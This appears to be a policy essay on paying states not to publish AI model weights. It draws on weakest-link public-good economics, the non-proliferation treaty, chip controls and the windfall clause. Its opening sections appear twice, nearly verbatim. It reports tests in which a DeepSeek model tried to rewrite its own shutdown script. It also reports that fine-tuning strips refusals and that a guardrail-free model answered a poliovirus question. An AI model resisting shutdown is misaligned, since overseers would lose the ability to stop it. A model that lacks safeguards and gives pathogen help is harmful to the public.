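# Paying states not to release AI models openly: windfall pledges, global AI funds and AI dividends

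## What would a state give up by forgoing open release?

Open release means publishing the weights of an AI model, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Companies in China, the United States and France all do it. This gives start-ups, universities and criminals around the world capable AI almost free of charge. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and they cross borders as easily as any other download. A country that wants to keep a dangerous model off the internet therefore depends on every other country whose companies could publish one. Persuading a state to hold its developers back might take money, perhaps from the very large profits that AI companies hope to make. Whether such a bargain could work depends first on what the state would give up.

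### Weights, and why nobody can unpublish them

The weights are the numbers, billions in a large model, that a developer tunes during training and that determine how the model responds to a user's input. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that producing weights takes enormous resources. Using them takes far fewer resources. A company that downloads finished weights can run the model on its own or rented computers, and can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behaviour. Many developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch, though they seldom need to.

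The alternative to open release is to keep the weights on the company's own servers. Customers then use the model through a website, an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), and receive only its answers. The provider can screen requests, add filters and block customers. Someone who downloads a model gets it without the provider's filters, which can make a large difference. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

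Governments can also cut off access to closed models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two closed models made by the American company Anthropic. Washington lifted the controls less than a month later, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a think-tank brief. No government can cut off and restore access in this way to an open model that thousands of people have already copied.

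Licences and built-in safeguards do not reliably prevent misuse of open models. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals at little cost, and even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy still thinks people make too much of irreversibility. He argues that most users get their models from a few sharing platforms and cloud companies, so a US ban could reach those companies and drive a dangerous model underground. He grants that it could not reach users and servers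 offshore.

That concession seems to me to be the larger half of the matter, and there is some evidence on how well blocked platforms hold.

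## What would a state give up by forgoing open release?

Open release means publishing the weights of an AI model, so that anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. Companies in China, the United States and France all do it. Start-ups, universities and criminals around the world therefore get capable AI almost free of charge. Nobody can recall the files once they are published, and they cross borders as easily as any other download. A country that wants a dangerous model kept off the internet therefore depends on every other country whose companies could publish one. Persuading a state to stop its developers from publishing weights might take money, perhaps from the very large profits that AI companies hope to make. Whether such a bargain could work depends first on what the state would give up.

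### Weights, and why nobody can unpublish them

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a developer tunes during training and that determine how the model responds to a user. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that producing weights takes enormous resources. Using them is far cheaper. A company that downloads finished weights can run the model on its own or rented computers. It can also change the model's behaviour by training it a little further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Many developers who publish weights don't release their training data and code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch, but they seldom need to.

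The alternative to open release is to keep the model's weights on the company's own servers. Customers then use the model through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) and receive only its answers. The provider can screen requests, add filters and shut out a customer, whereas someone who downloads a model gets it without the provider's filters. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

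Governments can also cut off access to a closed model, which they cannot do with an open one once thousands of people have copied it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two closed models from the American company Anthropic, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Washington lifted the controls within a month, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a think-tank brief.

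Licences and built-in safeguards do not reliably prevent misuse of open models. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but one was allegedly used in Chinese military work. Fine-tuning removes a model's refusals at little cost, and even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. When Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, the model answered.

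Yoon's test appears in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), but MacCarthy still thinks that banning a published model could do some good. Most users get their models from sharing platforms and cloud companies, he argues, and US law can reach those and drive a dangerous model underground. He grants that the law cannot easily reach users and servers offshore, which is a large concession. China bans Hugging Face, the biggest Western platform for sharing models, yet 41 percent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026. A ban may make a published model less common among law-abiding companies, but it cannot undo the model's release.

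A senior engineer at Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, gave Cheung and Wang a different reason for calm (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The engineer said the most advanced Chinese models are so big that few people have the computers to run them at a threatening scale. That may prevent a campaign of thousands of automated attacks, but it is less reassuring when a person wants just one good answer about a pathogen. The model files will also still be available when computing is cheaper.

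### Nine states hold back and the tenth does not

Suppose developers in ten states could each build a model that helps an amateur attack a power grid. Nine governments forbid publishing such a model, but the tenth allows it, and one of its companies uploads the weights. Within minutes, copies spread worldwide, including to users in the other nine countries. Those nine have given up whatever publishing would have brought them, and their power grids face the same attackers they would have faced without the bans.

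With open release, the most permissive state determines how much access everyone has, because one published copy is enough. With pollution, each polluter's cut lowers the total whatever the others do. If nine of ten equal polluters halve their emissions, the total falls by 45 percent even if the tenth changes nothing.

Nine states that forgo open release still gain something if a tenth state that allows it is slower. If the tenth state's developers are eight months behind, the capability stays out of public hands for those eight months, and defenders can use the time to repair the software that the model would help to attack. Restraint by most states thus delays public access by the time the best developer still free to publish needs to catch up.

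The reward for releasing a model openly grows as other states stop. If nine of ten states hold back, the tenth becomes the only supplier for every business that wants to run a strong model on its own machines. The same problem exists inside each country. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another judged too dangerous to release. A government that wants to hold back therefore has to bind all its developers, including small ones that nobody was watching.

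Few countries are *releaser states*, meaning that their developers can publish models near the frontier and their governments could stop them. Most are *dependent states*, which publish no such models and rely on those that others publish. Releaser states would have to be the ones to forgo open release, but dependent states would lose the models too.

### Giving up publication and giving up AI

A state that forgoes open release forbids its developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability, which it might define by tests of skill at hacking or biology. Developers could still release weaker models openly. They could also train more capable models, sell access to them through servers and supply them to their own government. The state's promise would also have to cover theft and leaks, since a stolen copy posted online does the same damage as an official release. RANE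 reports that Chinese officials have discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

Some companies already treat offering a model as a service and releasing its weights as separate decisions. A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 requires a separate approval for each. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will compare the candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models. The first comparison follows the ten states' reasoning that withholding a model achieves little if a rival has already published its equal. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes the conditions, which DeepSeek set itself and could presumably change.

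Other Chinese companies keep models closed for commercial reasons. ByteDance does not publish its Doubao models, and Alibaba, which has released most of its Qwen family, sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. According to Chinese media reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about API revenue. So firms give up different amounts by not publishing, and a firm may gain by keeping a particular model closed.

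A country as a whole would lose real benefits by forgoing open release. Many Chinese developers release models openly to win users, then earn money from cloud and support services, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Outsiders have built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission, and their work leads to further use and improvement. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that American customers will not trust a Chinese company's API, so a firm that keeps its models closed cannot enter that market. Beijing also has strategic reasons to favor open release, including its shortage of advanced chips.

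A state would give up far more by forgoing AI development than by forgoing open release. It would lose closed models as well as open ones, along with whatever AI might do for its army, laboratories and economy, and any rival that carried on would pull ahead. A halt to development would also be harder to verify, because a training run inside a guarded data centre is easier to hide than the public release of a model's weights. Anyone paying states not to release models openly is asking them to give up less, and so should be able to pay less than for a halt to advanced AI.

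### Who publishes, and under what rules

In August 2026 four of the five best open models came from China, by BOFIT's count. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, beat every rival on a front-end coding leaderboard based on developers' blind comparisons. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download by October. American companies also release open models. OpenAI has gpt-oss, Google has Gemma 4, and in August Meta was planning to release the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2. Europe's best-known publisher of open models is the French company Mistral.

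Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the source and the measure. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months. In June 2026 Loke and Casper wrote in The Wire China that the lag was consistently a few months. In written testimony to a US House committee that April, Kyle Chan put China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China was two years behind because it had 5 percent of America's computing power.

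The gap in dangerous skills is more useful here than an average over many tasks, and it can be small. RANE reported in July that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. If only the American companies held back such a skill, they might delay its spread only briefly.

China's government has so far let open releases continue while building the means to stop them. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this as a sign that the leadership had not yet decided how to balance the two. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would only have to register basic models, frontier models would face security assessments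 and export controls, and models bearing on national security would in principle not be published.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of tools for discovering vulnerabilities. It does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, or technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised near-automatic licences to developers who publish their technology, and described the easier routes as part of a "tiered and classified" approach, in answers published by the news site 凤凰网 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

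Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). A licence granted on request is a light burden, but it means that publication now needs a ministry's permission, which could one day be refused. Catherine Thorbecke makes much the same point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). The heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors at Shanghai's AI conference in July that they faced no pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

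The United States, by contrast, has some power over closed models and almost none over open ones. Its AI Action Plan endorses open models as a source of innovation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before deployment, but the resulting programme apparently excludes open models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia. Cheung and Wang find no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, with an exemption for published weights, but the government withdrew it two days before it was to take effect.

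The US government had not banned Chinese open models by mid-October 2026 either. It was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchasing (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). An American promise to forgo open release would therefore probably need a new law, while the Chinese government may soon have a licensing office that could enforce one.

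### The least a state would accept

A seller's *reservation price* is the lowest offer the seller will take. A homeowner who would rather stay put than sell for less than $300,000 has a reservation price of $300,000, whatever the house cost to build. A releaser state's reservation price is the least it would accept for giving up open release, counting everything its government cares about, including things that are hard to value in money.

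The price of forgoing open release rises with the customers and influence a state would lose, and falls with the government's own fears about the model, because an open model that helps attackers abroad also helps attackers at home. If a state would withhold a particular model for its own security anyway, paying it to do so would achieve nothing. China's proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology suggests that it would already withhold some capabilities without payment. The price of withholding an ordinary coding model would be much higher, because foreign businesses want it and Beijing has little reason to fear it.

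The payment a state would ask for also depends on what it expects other states to do. If it expects its rivals to keep publishing, it may ask for a lot to stop alone, since it would lose its users to them and gain no safety. If it expects all the others to stop, it would gain some safety by joining them, but it could also become the only supplier left by continuing to publish, and might ask for more for that reason.

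## Who would have to be paid, and who has proposed it?

A payment can prevent an open release only if it goes to a government that could otherwise allow one, and few governments are in that position. In January 2025 the companies building the most advanced general-purpose models were mainly in the United States and China, with firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Most plans for sharing the gains from AI would send them to dependent states, which have no release to prevent.

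### Releaser states and dependent states

A payment to a releaser state would have to cover the customers, outside help and influence that it would lose by forgoing open release. But if the Chinese government forbade Moonshot to publish its next model, a software company in Nairobi that had planned to build on it would also lose the chance to download the weights, adapt them to Swahili and keep its customers' records on its own computers. Kenya's government would have nothing to offer in exchange for payment, because Kenyan developers were not about to publish a frontier model and Moonshot can stop publishing without Kenya's consent.

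A dependent state may therefore have a good claim to compensation, but compensating it would not change anyone's decision to publish. Compensation is easy to confuse with payment for not publishing because the term *benefit sharing* covers any deliberate effort to spread AI's gains across borders. In 2024 the US government pledged $100 million to expand AI skills and access in developing countries. The same year, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. Such projects may do a lot of good, since only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. But Beijing receives none of the money, so doubling it would give Beijing no new reason to stop Moonshot from releasing its models openly.

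Aid to dependent states could still reduce what a releaser state asks for. If companies in Kenya had cheap and reliable access to closed models, fewer of them would want open ones, and China would give up less by not releasing its own models openly.

Some kinds of aid could also raise the total cost. Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing chips, data, training methods and skilled staff so that more countries can build their own AI. A country that became good at it would join the releaser states and might also have to be paid. A developer that cannot publish at home might also move abroad, so a lasting agreement would need promises from some states that publish nothing today.

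### The neighbour with the lowest dyke

If each resident of a low-lying island builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast, the lowest section of the dyke determines how safe everyone is. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. It benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. Each person therefore has a veto over the total, as Hirshleifer (1983) observed in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. In the earlier example of ten states, the one that allowed publication had the same veto.

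The other islanders have a selfish reason to help whoever has the lowest dyke. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, set out a simple model of such help. A rich country and a poor one each divide their money between private consumption, c, and protection. The level of protection that both enjoy, G, equals the smaller of their two contributions. Each country's satisfaction is

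u = A × c^(1−α) × G^α

where A is a positive constant and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the country puts on protection. A country would like to spend a share α of its wealth on protection, but it will not spend more than its neighbour does, because the excess would be wasted.

Suppose α is one half, A is 1, the rich country has 18 units of wealth and the poor country has 6. The poor country spends 3 on protection, and the rich country matches that and consumes the other 15. If the rich country gives the poor country 2 units, the poor country has 8 and spends 4 on protection. The rich country matches that and consumes 12. It loses 3 units of consumption and gains 1 of protection, but its satisfaction rises from √(15 × 3), about 6.7, to √(12 × 4), about 6.9. In this model, a cash gift benefits the rich country whenever the poor country starts with less than α/(1+α) of their combined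 wealth, here a third.

The rich country could build 2 units of dyke on its neighbour's coast instead of sending cash. The poor country would then cut its own spending on protection from 3 units to 2, and the outcome for both countries would be the same as with cash. In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999), the best mix of cash and direct provision for a selfish donor depends on the kind of public good.

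Cash and help in kind are no longer equivalent if the poor country is very poor or if one country can build dykes more cheaply. Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, showed that cash can be better for both countries if they produce the good equally efficiently. The case for cash is stronger if the recipient can produce it more cheaply than the donor.

Lei and colleagues compared cash with help in kind in an experiment with students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In some pairs the rich player had 6.25 units of play money and the poor player 3.75, and in others the split was 8.25 to 1.75. Cash produced more protection when the gap in wealth was small, and help in kind produced more when it was large, although the theory predicted that they would do equally well. Rich players who could choose preferred to help in kind, even when that was not in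 their interest.

The experiment is a poor guide to open release, because the donors could not attach conditions to their gifts. Money lets a poor country build a higher dyke, but a releaser state does not need money to stop publishing. If the United States sent China $50 billion with no conditions, Moonshot would have the same reasons to publish as before, so the payer has to make the money conditional on not publishing.

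### When a bargain is possible

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, study something closer to a purchase. In their model, countries first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the contributions that maximise their joint gain, and they can pay one another. Country i's payoff is B_i(Q) − C_i(q_i), its benefit from the overall level of protection, Q, minus the cost of its own contribution, q_i. As before, Q is the smallest contribution any country makes.

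In this model, cooperation among countries that differ fails without payments, but the right payments can sustain even an agreement that includes all of them. Each member receives what it would have got by leaving, plus a share of any surplus. No member then gains by leaving, however the members divide the surplus. If the total gain is too small to give every member what it would get by leaving, no system of payments can hold the group together.

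Suppose one releaser state would lose $40 billion by forgoing open release, after counting what it gains in safety, and the other states would gain safety worth $100 billion. Any payment between $40 billion and $100 billion would leave everyone better off. If the others would gain only $30 billion, it would not be worth it for them to pay the $40 billion the releaser state needs, whichever of them pays.

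Differences between countries can make such a deal easier, because those that care most can pay those that care least. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) examined environmental agreements with and without side payments. Payments increased cooperation when pollution hurt some countries more than others, but not when countries differed only in the cost of cutting it. A bargain over open release may therefore be most likely between a government that worries about harm to its hospitals and power grid and one that is less worried and mainly wants customers.

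Agreement is harder to reach on open release than on dyke-building. An islander who refuses to build a dyke only saves the cost of building it, whereas the last state still publishing models also gains the others' customers. That advantage may last only until the others start publishing again. If several states release models, each can say that the whole agreement depends on it and demand most of the surplus. Their demands could easily add up to more than the surplus.

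The payers also have an alternative, which limits what they will offer. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander worried about flooding can build a wall around their own land and stop depending on their neighbour. In Brooks's example, two people each own half of a square island. A dyke around the whole coast takes four lengths of wall, each as long as one side of the square. Either owner can enclose their own half with three lengths, and the other can then enclose the remaining half with two. Cooperation saves one length of wall, but if the neighbour hardly cares about flooding, the worried owner may do better alone.

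A country could defend itself against the misuse of open AI models by repairing software, protecting power stations better and stockpiling vaccines. A government would be foolish to pay other states more for their restraint than it would spend to get the same safety from its own defences. Defence may be the cheaper option against hacking, because a country can repair the flaws that a model finds. It is less promising against an engineered virus, which could spread before anyone had a vaccine.

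A government can order an industry to cut its pollution, usually without compensating it, but no world government can give states such orders. The economist Scott Barrett draws this contrast in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), and argues that international arrangements must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each country must find it worthwhile to keep its promise. A single payment in advance would not be self-enforcing, because once the money arrived, the releaser state could let its developers publish, and the payer could recover neither the money nor the weights. Annual payments that end at the first forbidden release would give the state a reason to go on holding back.

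### What the proposals would buy

Chips for Peace, which Cullen O'Keefe sketched in 2024, is a proposed bargain between governments. Countries in a coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate their own AI developers for safety and keep high-risk models from spreading to non-members. They would also share the benefits of AI, partly to compensate countries for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe was lead author on the windfall clause proposal, under which AI firms would promise to give away part of any extremely large profits.

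Publishing the weights of a high-risk model would break that promise, since non-members could download them. Chips for Peace would therefore restrict the most dangerous open releases as one consequence of a much broader agreement. It does not estimate what China, or any other state that releases models openly, would lose by accepting.

Michel Justen's proposal, also from 2024, is about what the US government could get in return for sharing AI's benefits. It might offer other states money, monitored access to its best models or military protection. In exchange, those states might join a coalition on safe AI, or give up some high-risk development and accept an American lead. Dennis and colleagues cite Justen for the idea that a state trailing in an AI race might prefer a dependable share of the gains to a costly contest it could lose.

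Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade a country to give up its advanced AI programme. The country might also demand power, such as a say in how the United States uses its strongest models. Giving up open release is a smaller sacrifice, so money is more likely to be enough.

Dennis and colleagues list several options. States or companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money. The money could come from company profits or taxes, and reach other countries as cash, shares in AI companies or grants from a global fund. The summary GovAI published with the report also mentions an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

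Dennis and colleagues describe three motives for sharing AI's benefits: helping poorer countries grow, letting countries develop and control their own technology, and pursuing geopolitical aims. For geopolitical reasons, a leading state might share benefits to win allies, calm a race or persuade others to accept safety rules. A government with such aims might well ask for restraint in return, but a donor who only wants to help poorer countries has no reason to. They also consider conditional payments to rivals. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them about their security and prosperity. Dennis and colleagues expect any such programme to face greater political and security obstacles than aid to other countries.

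Their catalogue lists open models as one way to share access to AI, alongside apps and APIs. That makes open release a benefit that a country provides, and a government that stopped it would be taking something away from dependent states. Those states would probably experience it that way, which helps explain why people who work on benefit sharing have not proposed paying for open release to stop.

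Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing the wrong things can do harm. In some models of AI competition, including one by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, giving technology to a country that is behind can tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Cash would help a country race less directly than chips or training methods would, though a government can spend cash on chips.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a more recent proposal from Oxford, includes safety in its definition of benefit sharing. It calls for a fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", and has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar would affect open release whenever a published model had such a capability. But the gains would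 go to "Global Majority" countries, a term that covers most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and most of these countries are dependent states. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would likewise help countries that lack AI capacity.

None of these proposals would pay a state specifically for not releasing models openly. Chips for Peace and the Oxford framework come closest, because both would try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Politics may be one reason. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives AI's benefits. The US Congress seems very unlikely to vote to pay China billions of dollars for not releasing its models openly.

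### The nuclear bargain

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they received confirmation of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, also teaches nuclear skills to its member states. O'Keefe took the name Chips for Peace from Atoms for Peace, the earlier American programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology.

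An AI treaty on the same pattern might promise reliable API access to countries that agreed not to build or publish dangerous models. Their hospitals and businesses could use advanced AI without having the weights, much as a country can run a reactor on imported fuel without knowing how to enrich uranium.

The nuclear treaty, however, rewarded countries without nuclear weapons for not acquiring them, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. A bargain over open release would have to reward countries that already have the models, so the treaty is a better guide to dealing with a country that might develop and release models later than with China or the United States.

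The nuclear powers promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which closely resembles a promise not to release AI models openly. Nobody had to pay them for it, because a country that handed out nuclear weapons would endanger itself and gain very little. But releasing an AI model openly usually benefits the country that does it, so states will probably agree to forgo this without payment only for models they fear, such as the malicious-code generators in China's draft export ban.

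### Could control of chips replace payment?

Paying every country that might publish a dangerous model would reward countries for becoming a threat. A government might fund a laboratory partly in the hope of being paid to restrain it. A coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could avoid this by threatening to cut off countries that allowed dangerous releases.

Such a threat is plausible because training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies dominate their production. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, makes the essential lithography machines, and the American firm Nvidia leads in chip design. The United States has already worked with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict China's access to chips. A coalition could also rent out computing power over the internet, which is much easier to withdraw than chips already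 shipped.

A threat, such as cutting off chip imports, can replace some or all of the payment. If a state would want $40 billion to forgo open release but would lose $50 billion without imported chips, it does better to forgo release even if nobody pays it. If it would lose only $25 billion, a payment of $15 billion makes up the difference.

India faced a similar combination over the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. It had planned to make and use more CFCs, the chemicals destroying the layer, and at first refused to join. But India could not trade with the countries that had signed, so its potential market was shrinking, and the treaty promised it money to phase the chemicals out. India signed in 1992, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

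The threat is much weaker against China, because the United States and its partners already restrict the sale of advanced chips there. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models despite these restrictions. A coalition could offer to lift them, but that would be a payment in kind and would help China train stronger models. The chip shortage also gives Beijing a reason to favour open release, because a company without enough chips to serve millions of foreign users can still let them run its model on their own machines.

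Chip controls would not restrain the United States either, since no ally can cut American companies off from Nvidia. Threatening to cut off chips would work best against countries that import them and are not yet releaser states, such as the United Arab Emirates. A coalition might be able to avoid paying those countries and save its money for China.

Even then, it would probably have to offer something to countries that publish no models. Chips can reach a forbidden buyer through a third country, so export controls depend on the cooperation of governments along the route. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing AI's benefits could help secure that cooperation. Some dependent states might therefore be paid after all, for helping police the chip trade.

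## How does the windfall clause work, and what would it pay?

If legislatures will not vote to pay releaser states for holding back, AI companies might supply the money, provided they promise it before they become rich. The windfall clause is a binding promise to share extremely large profits, and a firm that signs owes little or nothing if those profits never come. The clause's designers wanted to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to spread the gains widely. They did not have open release in mind, so its usefulness here depends on how much money it would produce, when the money would arrive and who would get it.

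### From Bostrom to a schedule of payments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the clause. Carrick Flynn, Allan Dafoe, Cullen O'Keefe and others at GovAI, then part of Oxford University, worked out the details. In a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out a schedule of payments and a worked example. In a full report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) added a legal analysis, replies to objections and some ideas for distributing the money. They wrote that they were not very confident that firms should adopt the clause.

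The schedule, or windfall function, works like an income tax with four brackets. It compares a firm's annual pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The dollar figures below assume a GWP of $115 trillion.

| Profits as a share of GWP | In dollars | Share of the profits in this bracket that the firm gives away |
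|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $115 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $115 billion to $1.15 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.15 trillion to $11.5 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | above $11.5 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues calculate what a firm would owe if its profits equaled 2% of gross world product (GWP). It would give nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of the firm's profits. In dollars, the firm would earn $2.3 trillion and owe about $240 billion. Almost all of this comes from the 20% bracket, because a firm that earned exactly 1% of GWP would owe only about $10 billion.

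The schedule sets its brackets as shares of GWP because a profit that is extraordinary today might be ordinary after decades of rapid growth. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so a firm always keeps part of any extra dollar it earns. The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is mainly meant to let firms get used to paying, and distributors get used to spending, while the sums are small. A record of payments would also make it harder for a firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a firm with windfall profits would in effect pay a second layer of tax.

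The schedule applies to each firm separately, so the total depends heavily on how concentrated profits are. One firm earning 5% of GWP would owe about $930 billion a year, while five firms earning 1% each would together owe about $52 billion on the same total profits. A state that accepted windfall payments in return for not releasing AI models openly would therefore be betting on a near-monopoly.

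Open release makes such a monopoly less likely, since a business that can download a good model for free has less reason to pay a high price for a closed one. If an agreement stopped open release, closed developers' profits would probably rise, and part of the increase could help pay for the agreement. Some of that money would come from customers in dependent states, who would be paying more for AI.

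### What today's firms would owe

In 2018, Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm whose profits exceeded 0.1% of gross world product. Profits at Apple, the most profitable technology company, were about 0.06%.

At least two technology companies have since passed the threshold. Nvidia made $120.1 billion after tax in the year to January 2026. Its accounts for the first nine months show a tax charge of $13.9 billion, so it earned at least $134 billion before tax over the full year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, according to Verdict, and its pre-tax profit was higher. Under the clause, Nvidia would have owed at least $190 million and Alphabet at least $170 million for those years.

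Nvidia's profits have grown quickly since then. It made $65.3 billion after tax in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Adding the three previous quarters gives only a rough total for the year, about $208 billion, because the figures mix standard and adjusted accounts. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16 to 18%, which implies about $250 billion before tax, or 0.22% of GWP.

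A firm earning $200 billion would owe 1% of the $85 billion above the threshold, which is $0.85 billion. Nvidia, at $250 billion, would owe about $1.35 billion, about a twentieth of what it returned to shareholders in the October quarter.

This is very little money for a bargain between states. In the earlier example, a releaser state would lose $40 billion by forgoing open release. A single firm would owe that much in one year only if it earned about $1.3 trillion, roughly five times what Nvidia earns now.

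It is also uncertain whether Nvidia would be asked to sign. The report is about firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, and Nvidia makes its money selling the chips that other companies' systems run on. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues that cloud providers, chipmakers and large companies that automate their work could all capture much of AI's value, so a pledge tailored to AI laboratories might miss a lot of it. It calls the original clause "likely insufficient", partly because firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that grew out of the proposal.

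Reinvestment can reduce what a firm owes even if the firm reports its profits honestly. Alphabet expected to make $175 billion to $185 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to results carried by the British firm James Sharp. Accountants spread the cost of data centres over several years, and each year's share reduces the reported profit. A company could therefore be building a very valuable business while owing very little under the clause.

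### What it costs to sign

A firm pays nothing when it signs, but it takes on a small chance of owing a great deal many years later. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the present value of that obligation, meaning the sum today that would be worth as much as the possible future payments.

The estimate is for a hypothetical firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, forecast a GWP of $268 trillion for 2060 (both figures are in 2010 dollars). The firm would give nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion a year. For simplicity, the estimate assumes that the firm owes the same amount every year for ever.

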